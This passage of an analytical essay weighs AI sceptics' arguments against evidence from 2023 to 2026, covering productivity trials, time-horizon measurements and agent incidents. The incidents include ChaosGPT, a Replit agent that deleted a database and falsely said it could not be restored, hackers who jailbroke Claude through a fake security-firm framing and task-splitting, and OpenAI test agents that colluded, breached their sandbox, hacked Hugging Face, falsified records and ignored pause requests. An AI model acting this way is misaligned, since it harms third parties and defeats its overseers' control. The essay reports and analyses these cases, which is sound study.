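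The trial was small, and the plausible range for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The setting also put AI at a disadvantage. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards that the programmers already knew, and fewer than half of the programmers had used the main AI tool before. Becker and colleagues warned that the result did not show that AI was useless elsewhere, or that later models wouldn't help in the same setting.

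The finding about the programmers' beliefs is more worrying than the slowdown. They were experts and could have ignored the AI whenever they liked, but they didn't notice that it was slowing them down. This is evidence against an assumption sceptics often make, that people will notice when a machine is no good and stop using it.

METR began a second trial that August with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first. In February 2026 it reported that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though neither result ruled out a small slowdown (METR 2026). METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because the trial was missing some of the people and tasks that AI helped most. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours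 alone but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. The programmers' reluctance to work without AI is only weak evidence that it was speeding them up, since people in the first trial had been just as sure that it was.

### The 95% figure

MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025) claimed that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI, despite $30–40 billion of investment. NANDA is a project at the MIT Media Lab that designs standards for networks of AI agents. When technology shares fell one week that summer, Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, thought investors had used the report as one of their excuses to sell.

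The report's own figures don't support the headline. It found that 60% of organisations had looked at AI systems built for a specific business task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into production. If those percentages all refer to the same organisations, then

$$\frac{5}{20} = 25\%$$

of the pilots succeeded, and most of the supposed failures had never tried. The report also set a high bar for success. Users or executives had to say that the tool had made a marked and lasting difference to productivity or profit, so a modest gain counted as failure. Ordinary chatbots did much better, with nearly 40% of organisations reporting that they had deployed them.

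In *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, Raynovich (2025) quotes Wharton professor Kevin Werbach, who read the document several times and could not tell where the 95% came from. Raynovich is not neutral, since his own firm sells a database of companies' successes with AI. But beSpacific's *How “95%” escaped into the world and why so many believed it* quotes a separate attempt to trace the number, which also found it "not reliable". NANDA had something to gain too, because it concluded that companies needed AI that remembers and learns from feedback, and it was designing standards for such systems. Kahn raised this possible conflict of interest but saw no sign that it had skewed the results.

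Even if the number were sound, it would have little to do with how dangerous AI is. A bank may get no profit from a chatbot because its staff won't change how they work, or because the tool doesn't retain what they entered last week. Neither problem would stop a fraudster from using a chatbot to write a hundred convincing emails.

### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users disliked its colder manner, and the company brought back an older model, GPT-4o. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025). Gary Marcus called the model "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". The computer scientist Cal Newport quoted him in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, which asked whether AI might not improve much for a while. Fortune (2025) reported that people in the industry had become reluctant to talk about artificial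 general intelligence (AGI).

GPT-5 was a smaller improvement on the models just before it than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. But OpenAI had released o3 less than four months earlier, whereas nearly three years had separated GPT-3 from GPT-4. A company that releases improvements as it makes them will have fewer dramatic launches, even if it is progressing just as fast. Weeks before GPT-5's release, AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* argued that the verdict on GPT-5 owed more to expectations than to the model itself.

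### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

Two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, wrote in a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He meant forecasts in which one company's model starts improving itself, leaves its rivals behind and quickly becomes a superintelligence. He pointed out that the leading models were instead scoring about the same and overtaking one another, which he thought shouldn't be possible in a rapid take-off. He also wrote that models still set none of their own goals, that people had to prompt them heavily and check their work, and that predictions of job losses were as overhyped as AGI.

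Sacks hedged more than the headlines suggested, praising the models' progress and allowing that the situation "could change". He also based his argument much more on competition between companies than on AI's mistakes. The economist Tyler Cowen, who posted Sacks's text on his blog, was pleased with GPT-5 but agreed with Sacks that it did not support the extreme scenarios.

A close race offers some reassurance that no single machine or company will pull so far ahead that nobody else can match it. It does nothing to prevent accidents, and it may make misuse easier. Sacks welcomed open models that offer 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, but criminals can download those models too. A close race also doesn't rule out acceleration, because companies can all speed up together and remain level.

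In the weeks after the launch, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". The launch was at most evidence against AGI arriving within months, but people who called AGI imminent usually meant within a few years.

In *GPT-5* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz warned that the model's botched release might give Washington the false impression that progress had stopped. By November, Sacks was attacking his opponents' motives as well as their forecasts. He blamed the public's dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. In January 2026, Sacks warned that pessimism could cause America to lose the AI race, according to Fortune (2026).

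### Did the summer's evidence change policy?

Officials publicly cited the evidence within days, but the federal campaign against state AI laws was already under way. The House of Representatives voted on 22 May 2025 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. That was before the Apple paper, the METR trial, the MIT report or GPT-5. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, more than a month before Sacks's post.

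The campaign resumed after the summer. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Its stated reasons were that companies faced fifty different sets of rules and that some states were pushing them to build ideological bias into their models. They did not include the argument that AI was too weak to be dangerous. Improve the News' *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential* similarly summarises the Republican case as a fear of censorship and a wish for one federal standard.

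The disappointment with GPT-5 may have made moves against regulation easier to defend, by making the people who wanted strict rules look foolish. But it didn't start the campaign against regulation, which had already begun, and there is no public record of any official changing position because of it.

AI's weaknesses in 2025 would have been a poor reason for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, because they would have had to last until 2035 to justify it. Seven months after publishing its finding about programmers, METR thought the finding was probably out of date.

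### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had made a much better case against alarm that April, in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they meant that AI was comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world greatly, but over decades and with people in charge throughout. Their argument doesn't depend on the mistakes models make, so improvements in the models don't refute it.

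"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, and the slow process by which people and institutions change how they work. Faster invention does not automatically speed up the other two. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric power, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One company's software for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

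Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that making the model itself safe can prevent misuse. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. They would put most of the defences elsewhere, for example in email filters and in the software that attackers target. They therefore favour resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and recover from harm, over attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, which would leave everybody exposed at once if those few failed.

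Narayanan and Kapoor's approach, unlike a ban on state laws, requires substantial government action. They want officials to collect reports of AI failures, protect whistleblowers and fund research on risks. They object mainly to drastic measures that make sense only if superintelligence is near.

The delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe protect people only from harms that require wide adoption. Hospitals may need twenty years to reorganise around AI, but hackers can start using a new model the day it comes out, and so can the company that built it. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that defenders get the same tools. Large software companies do, but a small hospital may not install a security fix for months.

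### Fifteen months later

Several of the summer's claims were about the present or had no date, so only some of them can get a clear score.

| Claim | Evidence by November 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models are close together (Sacks) | OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index | Held |
| AI may stay about as good as it is for a while (a possibility Newport raised) | A mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis | Failed |
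| Forecasts of a rapid take-off were wrong (Sacks) | AI is speeding up AI research, but no company has left the others behind | Undecided |
| Imminent AGI has been proven wrong (Krishnan) | No agreed definition or date | Undecided |
| Predictions of job losses are overhyped (Sacks) | Companies have cut fewer jobs than they expected | Undecided |

The entry on take-off depends mostly on METR's 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October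 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. AI speeding up AI development is the process those forecasts describe, though a doubling is far short of the explosion Sacks had in mind. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

Programmers also now report much larger gains. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. People in the 2025 trial thought they had needed 80% of the usual time when they had really needed 119%, so they underestimated their time by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents were wrong by the same factor, their real speed-up would be

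$$\frac{3}{1.19/0.80} \approx 2.$$

Nobody knows whether the same correction applies. METR's staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids self-reports by giving everyone the same job, making a training program run faster, and randomly assigning each person one of two Claude models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot has no comparison group working without AI, but a gap that large between models makes the 2025 trial a poor guide to current tools. Epoch AI found that, on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor to OpenAI's Codex project produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. It used AI models to estimate how long the work would have taken an experienced programmer without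 AI.

Sceptics still have a good case on economic returns. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), a survey of companies, reports that 39% expect AI to shrink their workforce in the coming year, up from 32% a year before. But only about half as many companies reported actual cuts over the past year as had expected them. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, since managers can read about a new model in a day but may take years to reorganise a department around it. (McKinsey sells advice on AI, which gives it a reason to describe the returns as on their way.)

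In September 2026, after Anthropic employees said publicly that AI might kill billions of people, Newport published *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He still denied that Anthropic or OpenAI could build a superintelligence, but he no longer treated that as a reason not to worry about what they were doing.

### Direction, speed and scale

In November 2026, Williams counts Narayanan among the responsible sceptics and describes the position they argue against. It holds that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce machines far more capable than any person, and that those machines will transform the world within years rather than decades. Each claim predicts the direction, speed and scale of change. Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments count only against the predicted speed and scale.

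He concedes that the length of software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate has been doubling every three to four months since 2024. He also credits the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 scenario for the years up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well.

He doubts the position partly because enormous, sudden changes are rare, so anyone who predicts one needs strong evidence. This is a sensible starting point, but evidence can raise a low probability a lot. Suppose somebody gives the whole position a 1% chance, then sees evidence that is ten times as likely if the position is right as if it is wrong. The odds go from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%. That person should still expect the position to be wrong, but most people would take a 9% chance of a serious loss, such as losing their house, seriously.

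Williams accepts this consequence. He says that no sceptical argument he knows of is decisive, so responsible sceptics have to allow that their opponents might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. Legislators who share his doubts about speed would therefore want rules they can tighten quickly if those doubts prove wrong, and a ten-year ban on state laws would have made that harder.

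## Agents that bungled and agents that broke in, 2023 to 2026

In August 2025, Sacks wrote that people still had to prompt models heavily and check their work, which was a fair description. Developers had been trying to remove much of that supervision since the spring of 2023, when a free program called Auto-GPT began running OpenAI's models in a loop. Auto-GPT prompted the model for a step towards a goal, carried it out, passed back the result and prompted it for the next step. At first, agents of this kind were known mainly for their failures.

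### ChaosGPT, a shop and a deleted database

In April 2023 someone set up a version of Auto-GPT called ChaosGPT with the goals of destroying humanity, dominating the world and becoming immortal. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, it ran on GPT-3.5 and could browse the web, save files, run code and talk to other agents. It searched Google for the most powerful weapon ever built and found the Tsar Bomba, which the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It reasoned that it would need more power to get such a weapon, that it could gain power by manipulating people, and that it should do this legally. It therefore posted on Twitter that humanity was destructive and selfish.

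IFLScience reported that ChaosGPT gained over 7,000 followers and tried to manipulate people, including by offering rewards to those who accepted its superiority. The site found this laughable but thought such programs might become a concern as AI improved.

ChaosGPT could reach the internet and run programs, so its lack of skill was the main limit on the damage. It is about the best example the doubters have. Destroying humanity would take nearly every ability on Brooks's list, and GPT-3.5 had few of them. But anyone can give a better model the same goals, and GPT-3.5's weakness offers no protection against that model. Brooks had also been reassured by machines' lack of intent, but ChaosGPT's user supplied a crude substitute in a few lines of text.

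Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, with help from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety. The model chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, who soon learned to talk it into discounts. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. Anthropic recalled that December that the shop had lost money, that employees had goaded the model into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and that it had at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

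The damage was small because Anthropic had given the model only one small shop to run on a small budget, and people from Andon Labs did the physical work. The model's lack of skill caused the losses and did nothing to limit them. By December, newer models with better tools had mostly stopped the shop losing money. One of the most useful changes was a rule that the model had to look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price.

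In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was building software with an agent from the company Replit and had declared a freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it.

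The agent had all the skill it needed, since deleting a database can take a single command. The damage was temporary because the data was still recoverable and Lemkin didn't take the agent's word for it. If he had, the agent's second mistake would have made the first one permanent. Replit then separated the databases that agents experiment on from the ones customers rely on, a precaution that works however bad the agent is. (The agent also wrote that it had panicked. People write that sort of thing after such a mistake, so it is poor evidence of what went wrong inside the model.)

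### Time horizons

Most work takes many steps, and METR's "time horizon" has become the usual measure of how much of it an agent can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which an agent should succeed at a given rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

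METR pays professionals to do the tasks, which are mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each model six times on every task. It then fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon,

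$$h_{80} = \frac{h}{4^{1/k}}.$$

If *k* is about the same for every model, so is the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon. That fits the data fairly well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes the gap as a roughly constant multiple that is not closing as models improve. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of less than half an hour, roughly a fifth as long.

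In METR's original data, horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). Metavert's fit for October 2026 puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, a little over four months, with a plausible range of 104 to 158 days. At that rate, horizons grow about sevenfold in a year.

Together, the steady gap and the steady growth turn unreliability into a delay. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, it needs about 2.3 doublings to catch up, which takes

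$$129 \times \log_2 5 \approx 300 \text{ days}.$$

If the best agents manage a task half the time today, they should manage it four times out of five in about ten months. Extending the same curve to 99% gives a horizon about 200 times shorter than the 50% one, and a delay of a bit under three years. That is a rough extrapolation, because METR doesn't report 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, and one faulty task could distort the result. But the delay shows how a sceptic and an enthusiast can both be right about the same agents. The newest tasks agents can do will always be ones they do unreliably, so someone who waits for reliability before worrying will start a year or more later than someone who watches capability.

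The measured time horizons are less certain than the trend. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. As of January, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Metavert adds that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on the longest tasks as illegitimate, so undetected cheating would inflate the longest horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty about human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

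METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that when models designed tests for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who had written *AI as Normal Technology* with Narayanan, said he wasn't surprised.

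AI agents have poor judgement, which should hinder them in running a company or outwitting a government. It matters less for breaking into computers, because an intruder can usually tell at once whether a step has worked. In this respect, hacking is more like programming and mathematics, which models have learned fastest.

### Three hundred steps and three hundred tries

Suppose an agent gets each step of a plan right 99% of the time, and the plan has 300 steps. If any mistake ruins it, the plan succeeds with probability

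$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

Now suppose a much worse agent, which fails 99% of the time at a single task, gets 300 independent tries. The chance that at least one works is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95.$$

Incompetence protects people from a rogue AI that has to carry out a long plan, because even an excellent agent will nearly always get some step wrong and fail. It doesn't protect them from a criminal who can run an agent many times and needs only one success, since even a terrible agent will nearly always succeed given enough tries.

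Both results depend on assumptions that don't hold for real agents. If an agent catches and fixes half of its mistakes, the long plan's chance of success rises from 5% to 22%, and if it fixes nine out of ten, to 74%. Recovering from errors therefore matters more than a small gain in accuracy, and leading systems still did it badly at the end of 2025.

Repeated tries help less if the same thing goes wrong each time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying doesn't help with the tasks it always fails, but an attacker can also change targets. If an agent can always open 1% of doors and never the other 99%, 300 tries at one door give it a 1% chance of getting in, while one try at each of 300 doors gives it a 95% chance of opening at least one.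 A company with good locks can therefore be fairly safe from such an agent even when the agent is likely to break in somewhere else in the city.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude models to spy on companies and government agencies. Anthropic had noticed the campaign in mid-September and was highly confident that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. They targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a few. They got the model to help by telling it that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests, and by splitting the work into small tasks that looked harmless.

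Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. For instance, it reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as secret. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

It was an obstacle, but a cheap one. When ChatGPT invented cases for Schwartz, he put them before a judge without checking, and the errors did the harm. A hacker who receives an invented password tries it, finds that it fails, and moves on. With 30 targets the campaign could also afford to fail often. If each attempt had only a one in ten chance, and the attempts were independent, the hackers would still have got in somewhere with probability

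$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96.$$

Some security researchers doubted the story or thought Anthropic had oversold it. The company had published few of the technical details that other defenders would need to look for the same intruders, and the hackers had relied mostly on ordinary, freely available tools. Anthropic also sells AI for defence against hackers. LeCun told a US senator alarmed by the report, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." A desire for regulatory capture would be a reason to read Anthropic's account sceptically, but a company has little to gain from inventing evidence that its own product made things up. The use of ordinary tools isn't much comfort either, because the model did most of the work of running them, which skilled people could already do.

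Anthropic's staff ended the campaign. Over about ten days they mapped what the hackers were doing, banned their accounts and told the organisations they had attacked. They could do this because the model ran on Anthropic's computers. Nobody could have cut off hackers who ran a downloaded model on their own computers.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Eight months later, agents carried out a larger intrusion that nobody had ordered. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent gets software with a known weakness and has to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI ran the models without some of the safeguards that its released products have, to see what the models could do at their best. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate each one from the internet and from the other agents.

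Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, because it can be hard to tell whether a weakness is exploitable. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one found that it could leave messages for the others in a system that supplied them all with software.

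METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, counts about 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. The agents divided up the work, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. They soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task, within four hours according to a summary with the same title by Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood.

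That would have been enough to pass. But some agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check *how* they had found the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, yet hundreds of agents spent days working on ways to get around it, including ways to falsify the records of what they had done.

They attacked Hugging Face in search of clues about the scorer. One agent found working login details that users had exposed online, and posted them to the board. The next day it found a way to make the company's servers return private data. After another agent reproduced the method, hundreds stopped their other work and joined in, and about 700 took part overall. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Afterwards, agents also took control of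 part of OpenAI's own research network.

According to OpenAI, the attack did not improve the agents' scores. Some agents crashed their own machines while experimenting, and others ignored requests to pause and blocked one another's work. A sceptic could cite all of this as bungling. The agents were bad at judging whether the project was worth doing but good at the individual steps, each of which either worked or visibly failed. METR found the same gap between judgement and tasks that a computer can score.

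The message board also changed the arithmetic. An agent on its own has to manage every step of an attack. In a group that shares its results, each step needs only one agent to succeed, and the rest can copy it. With *n* agents, *m* steps and a chance *p* that any one agent manages a given step, the group gets through with probability

$$\left[1-(1-p)^n\right]^m.$$

If an attack has ten steps and an agent has a 1% chance of completing each one, a single agent would succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts. A group of 700 would succeed about 99% of the time if one agent's success at a step let all of them move on to the next. The 1% is invented, and real agents are much less independent than this assumes, because copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. But testing one agent at a time could still badly underestimate what a group can do. METR's investigators thought that the group they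 investigated reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long time to work.

Many agents noted in their reasoning that an attack on Hugging Face was outside their task, but most went ahead. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them soon joined it. At least one stayed out after concluding that the others' actions were malicious.

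Several things limited the damage. The agents sought information about a test and largely ignored everything else Hugging Face had. Many of their runs, including those of all the main coordinators METR identified, had ended by the morning of 12 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. OpenAI's staff did not help limit the damage, because they first discovered the activity on 19 July, when an alert led them to it.

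Whether this was loss of control depends on how the term is defined. The agents acted against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and for eleven days nobody at OpenAI stopped them. The loss of control was short and reversible, since staff could shut the agents down once they understood what was happening. Greenblatt reports that the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive humans. Their attempts at concealment were aimed at the automatic scorer.

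### The sceptics' replies

LeCun, by then running his own company, AMI Labs, said he had "zero concerns" about the breach. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), an interview published on 1 October, he called such incidents "totally preventable". He said the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain the agents, were "leaky and horribly designed", and that many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had likewise held OpenAI's management responsible.

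LeCun also said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." OpenAI asked the agents to break into the software it had given them, but nobody asked them to attack another company. The agents were pursuing a high score, and OpenAI found that an earlier training run had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. LeCun's statement is true only if rewarding a behavior counts as asking for it, and in that case he is describing specification gaming, which people like Russell had been warning him about. OpenAI's account of the breach includes an animation of the boat going round its lagoon, an earlier example of the same problem.

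He used to base his confidence on sandboxes. In June 2023, Fortune (2023) reported him as saying that people "are not stupid enough to roll out infinite power" to systems they had not thoroughly tested in sandboxes. The breach doesn't strictly contradict this, because OpenAI was testing its models and never meant to release the main one involved. But if one of the richest companies in the field builds horribly designed sandboxes, testing in them is much less reassuring than he made it sound.

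His argument about extinction is stronger. Agents that spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist are not close to running the world, and a poor sandbox is easier to fix than a hostile superintelligence. He also disagrees with the many sceptics who think AI companies talk about catastrophe to advertise their products. He called such talk "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

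That September, after a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic had warned on television that humanity might not survive the next five years, Gary Marcus took a middle position in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He agreed that AI was already doing harm and carried many real risks, but he called the end-of-the-world scenarios absurd and thought constant attention to them had made matters worse. The breach is consistent with the case he made to the Senate in 2023 for regulating unreliable systems.

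Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that 17,600 recorded actions "do not make a rogue AI", and that people should separate what the models did from what the system around them permitted. This distinction helps engineers decide what to repair. It is less useful for judging danger, because every AI system acts within what its surroundings permit, and ChaosGPT did little even though its surroundings permitted a good deal.

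Critics also criticized the investigation. OpenAI set its scope and dates and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that any removals important to the conclusions are noted in the report. The investigators spent six days on site. They had so much material that they relied on AI agents to read most of it, and used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They could not question the main model. Some readers complained that these terms let OpenAI take credit for an independent inquiry without submitting to one, and asked for the kind of access the NTSB has after a crash.

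The criticism is fair, and it affects some findings more than others. METR inferred the agents' goals from records that OpenAI supplied. The evidence that a break-in happened doesn't depend on OpenAI, because Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The investigation didn't cover how OpenAI's safeguards failed, so outsiders have to rely mainly on the company's own account of that.

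### Whether carelessness makes the danger smaller

OpenAI's word is not flattering. Its published accounts record a series of chances to stop the agents:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an earlier message board, and internet access it should not have had | The leaders who later handled the July incident did not learn how important this was |
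| 27 June | An alert, which they traced to agents in an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that they need not stop the test |
| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator access to the shared system, which had crashed under their activity | Took the system offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity | Began stopping the test, and linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

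So LeCun has good evidence that people were careless. It is less clear that this is a reason for calm. Suppose that each try at an attack succeeds with probability *p*, and that each failed try leads somebody to shut the whole thing down with probability *a*. If the tries can otherwise go on for as long as it takes, the attack succeeds before anyone stops it with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,a}.$$

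For an agent with a 1% chance at each try:

| Chance that a failed try gets the agents shut down | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

The agent is equally incompetent in every row. The rows differ in how closely people watch it and whether they act on what they see. LeCun is right that better supervision could have prevented the breach, since it would have moved OpenAI up the table. But carelessness is part of the risk, so blaming it doesn't show that the risk was small. Investigators also found that carelessness contributed to the Tempe crash, and nobody concluded from this that Uber's car had been safe.

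Carelessness is reassuring only if there is reason to expect less of it next time, and there is some reason to. After the breach, OpenAI restricted internet access, began building more isolated sandboxes and put much more computing power into monitoring what agents write in their reasoning. It also says that the guardrails in its released products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Hugging Face lost some data and a lot of staff time, but this was a small loss compared with the value of learning that such monitoring is necessary.

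However, the repair of early July lasted about a day. OpenAI removed the shared login details and blocked the routes it knew about, but by 8 July agents had found a new way to leave messages and reach the internet. Better models will also raise *p*, so supervisors have to improve just to keep the risk the same. And some people who run such agents won't try to contain them. The hackers of 2025, for example, would have had no reason to put theirs in a sandbox. OpenAI expects that other companies' models, including ones that anyone can download, will soon be about as capable as the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

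## Limited ability as a company's formal safety argument

In March 2023, three years before its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI published evidence that its best model was too incompetent to escape. The safety appendix to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, called a system card, reported that GPT-4 was "ineffective" at autonomous replication, which means copying itself to new computers and finding the money and computing power to keep running, all without human help.

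Sceptics had made claims like this for years, but OpenAI had asked outsiders to test the claim and published the test's limits along with the result.

### The GPT-4 replication test

The testers came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR. In the best-known episode, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. It hired a person through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment.

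*AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit account and suggested hiring somebody. GPT-4 came up with only the excuse, though people often retell the episode as a machine scheming its way past a barrier. The model did much worse at the technical work, where it made things up and its longer plans failed.

The test probably understated what GPT-4 could do. ARC couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further) on the tasks, and it tested earlier versions than the one OpenAI released. The released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, both of which would have helped. So OpenAI wrote only that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating. Elsewhere in the system card, it warned that false statements could become more dangerous as models became more truthful, because users would come to trust the models. OpenAI was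 right to treat GPT-4's unreliability both as a reason to worry less about escape and as a hazard for ordinary users.

Later evidence strengthened the 2023 finding about GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that GPT-4o completed some steps of the replication tasks but had no successes in 100 trials. GPT-4 was less capable, so it very likely couldn't have succeeded either. Nobody has reported either model spreading itself across the internet.

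Even so, zero out of 100 is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the trials were independent, a true success rate of up to about 3% would still be plausible. That might be enough for something that copies itself. If each copy gets *k* attempts before somebody shuts it down, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the number of copies tends to grow whenever

$$kp > 1.$$

At a 3% success rate, 34 attempts would be enough. GPT-4o's rate was probably well below that, since it also failed all ten of its trials on machine-learning engineering tasks from METR.

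A company that says its model can't replicate also has to say what it means by replication. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), from the same group of testers, tests whether an agent can gather resources, make copies of itself and adapt to new problems. It doesn't require the agent to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because somebody may already have made them available. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) instead requires a system to copy itself onto another machine and run there, and reports that 11 of 32 systems did so. The two results don't conflict, because copying files to a machine within reach is much easier than earning the money to rent one.

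### Building an inability argument

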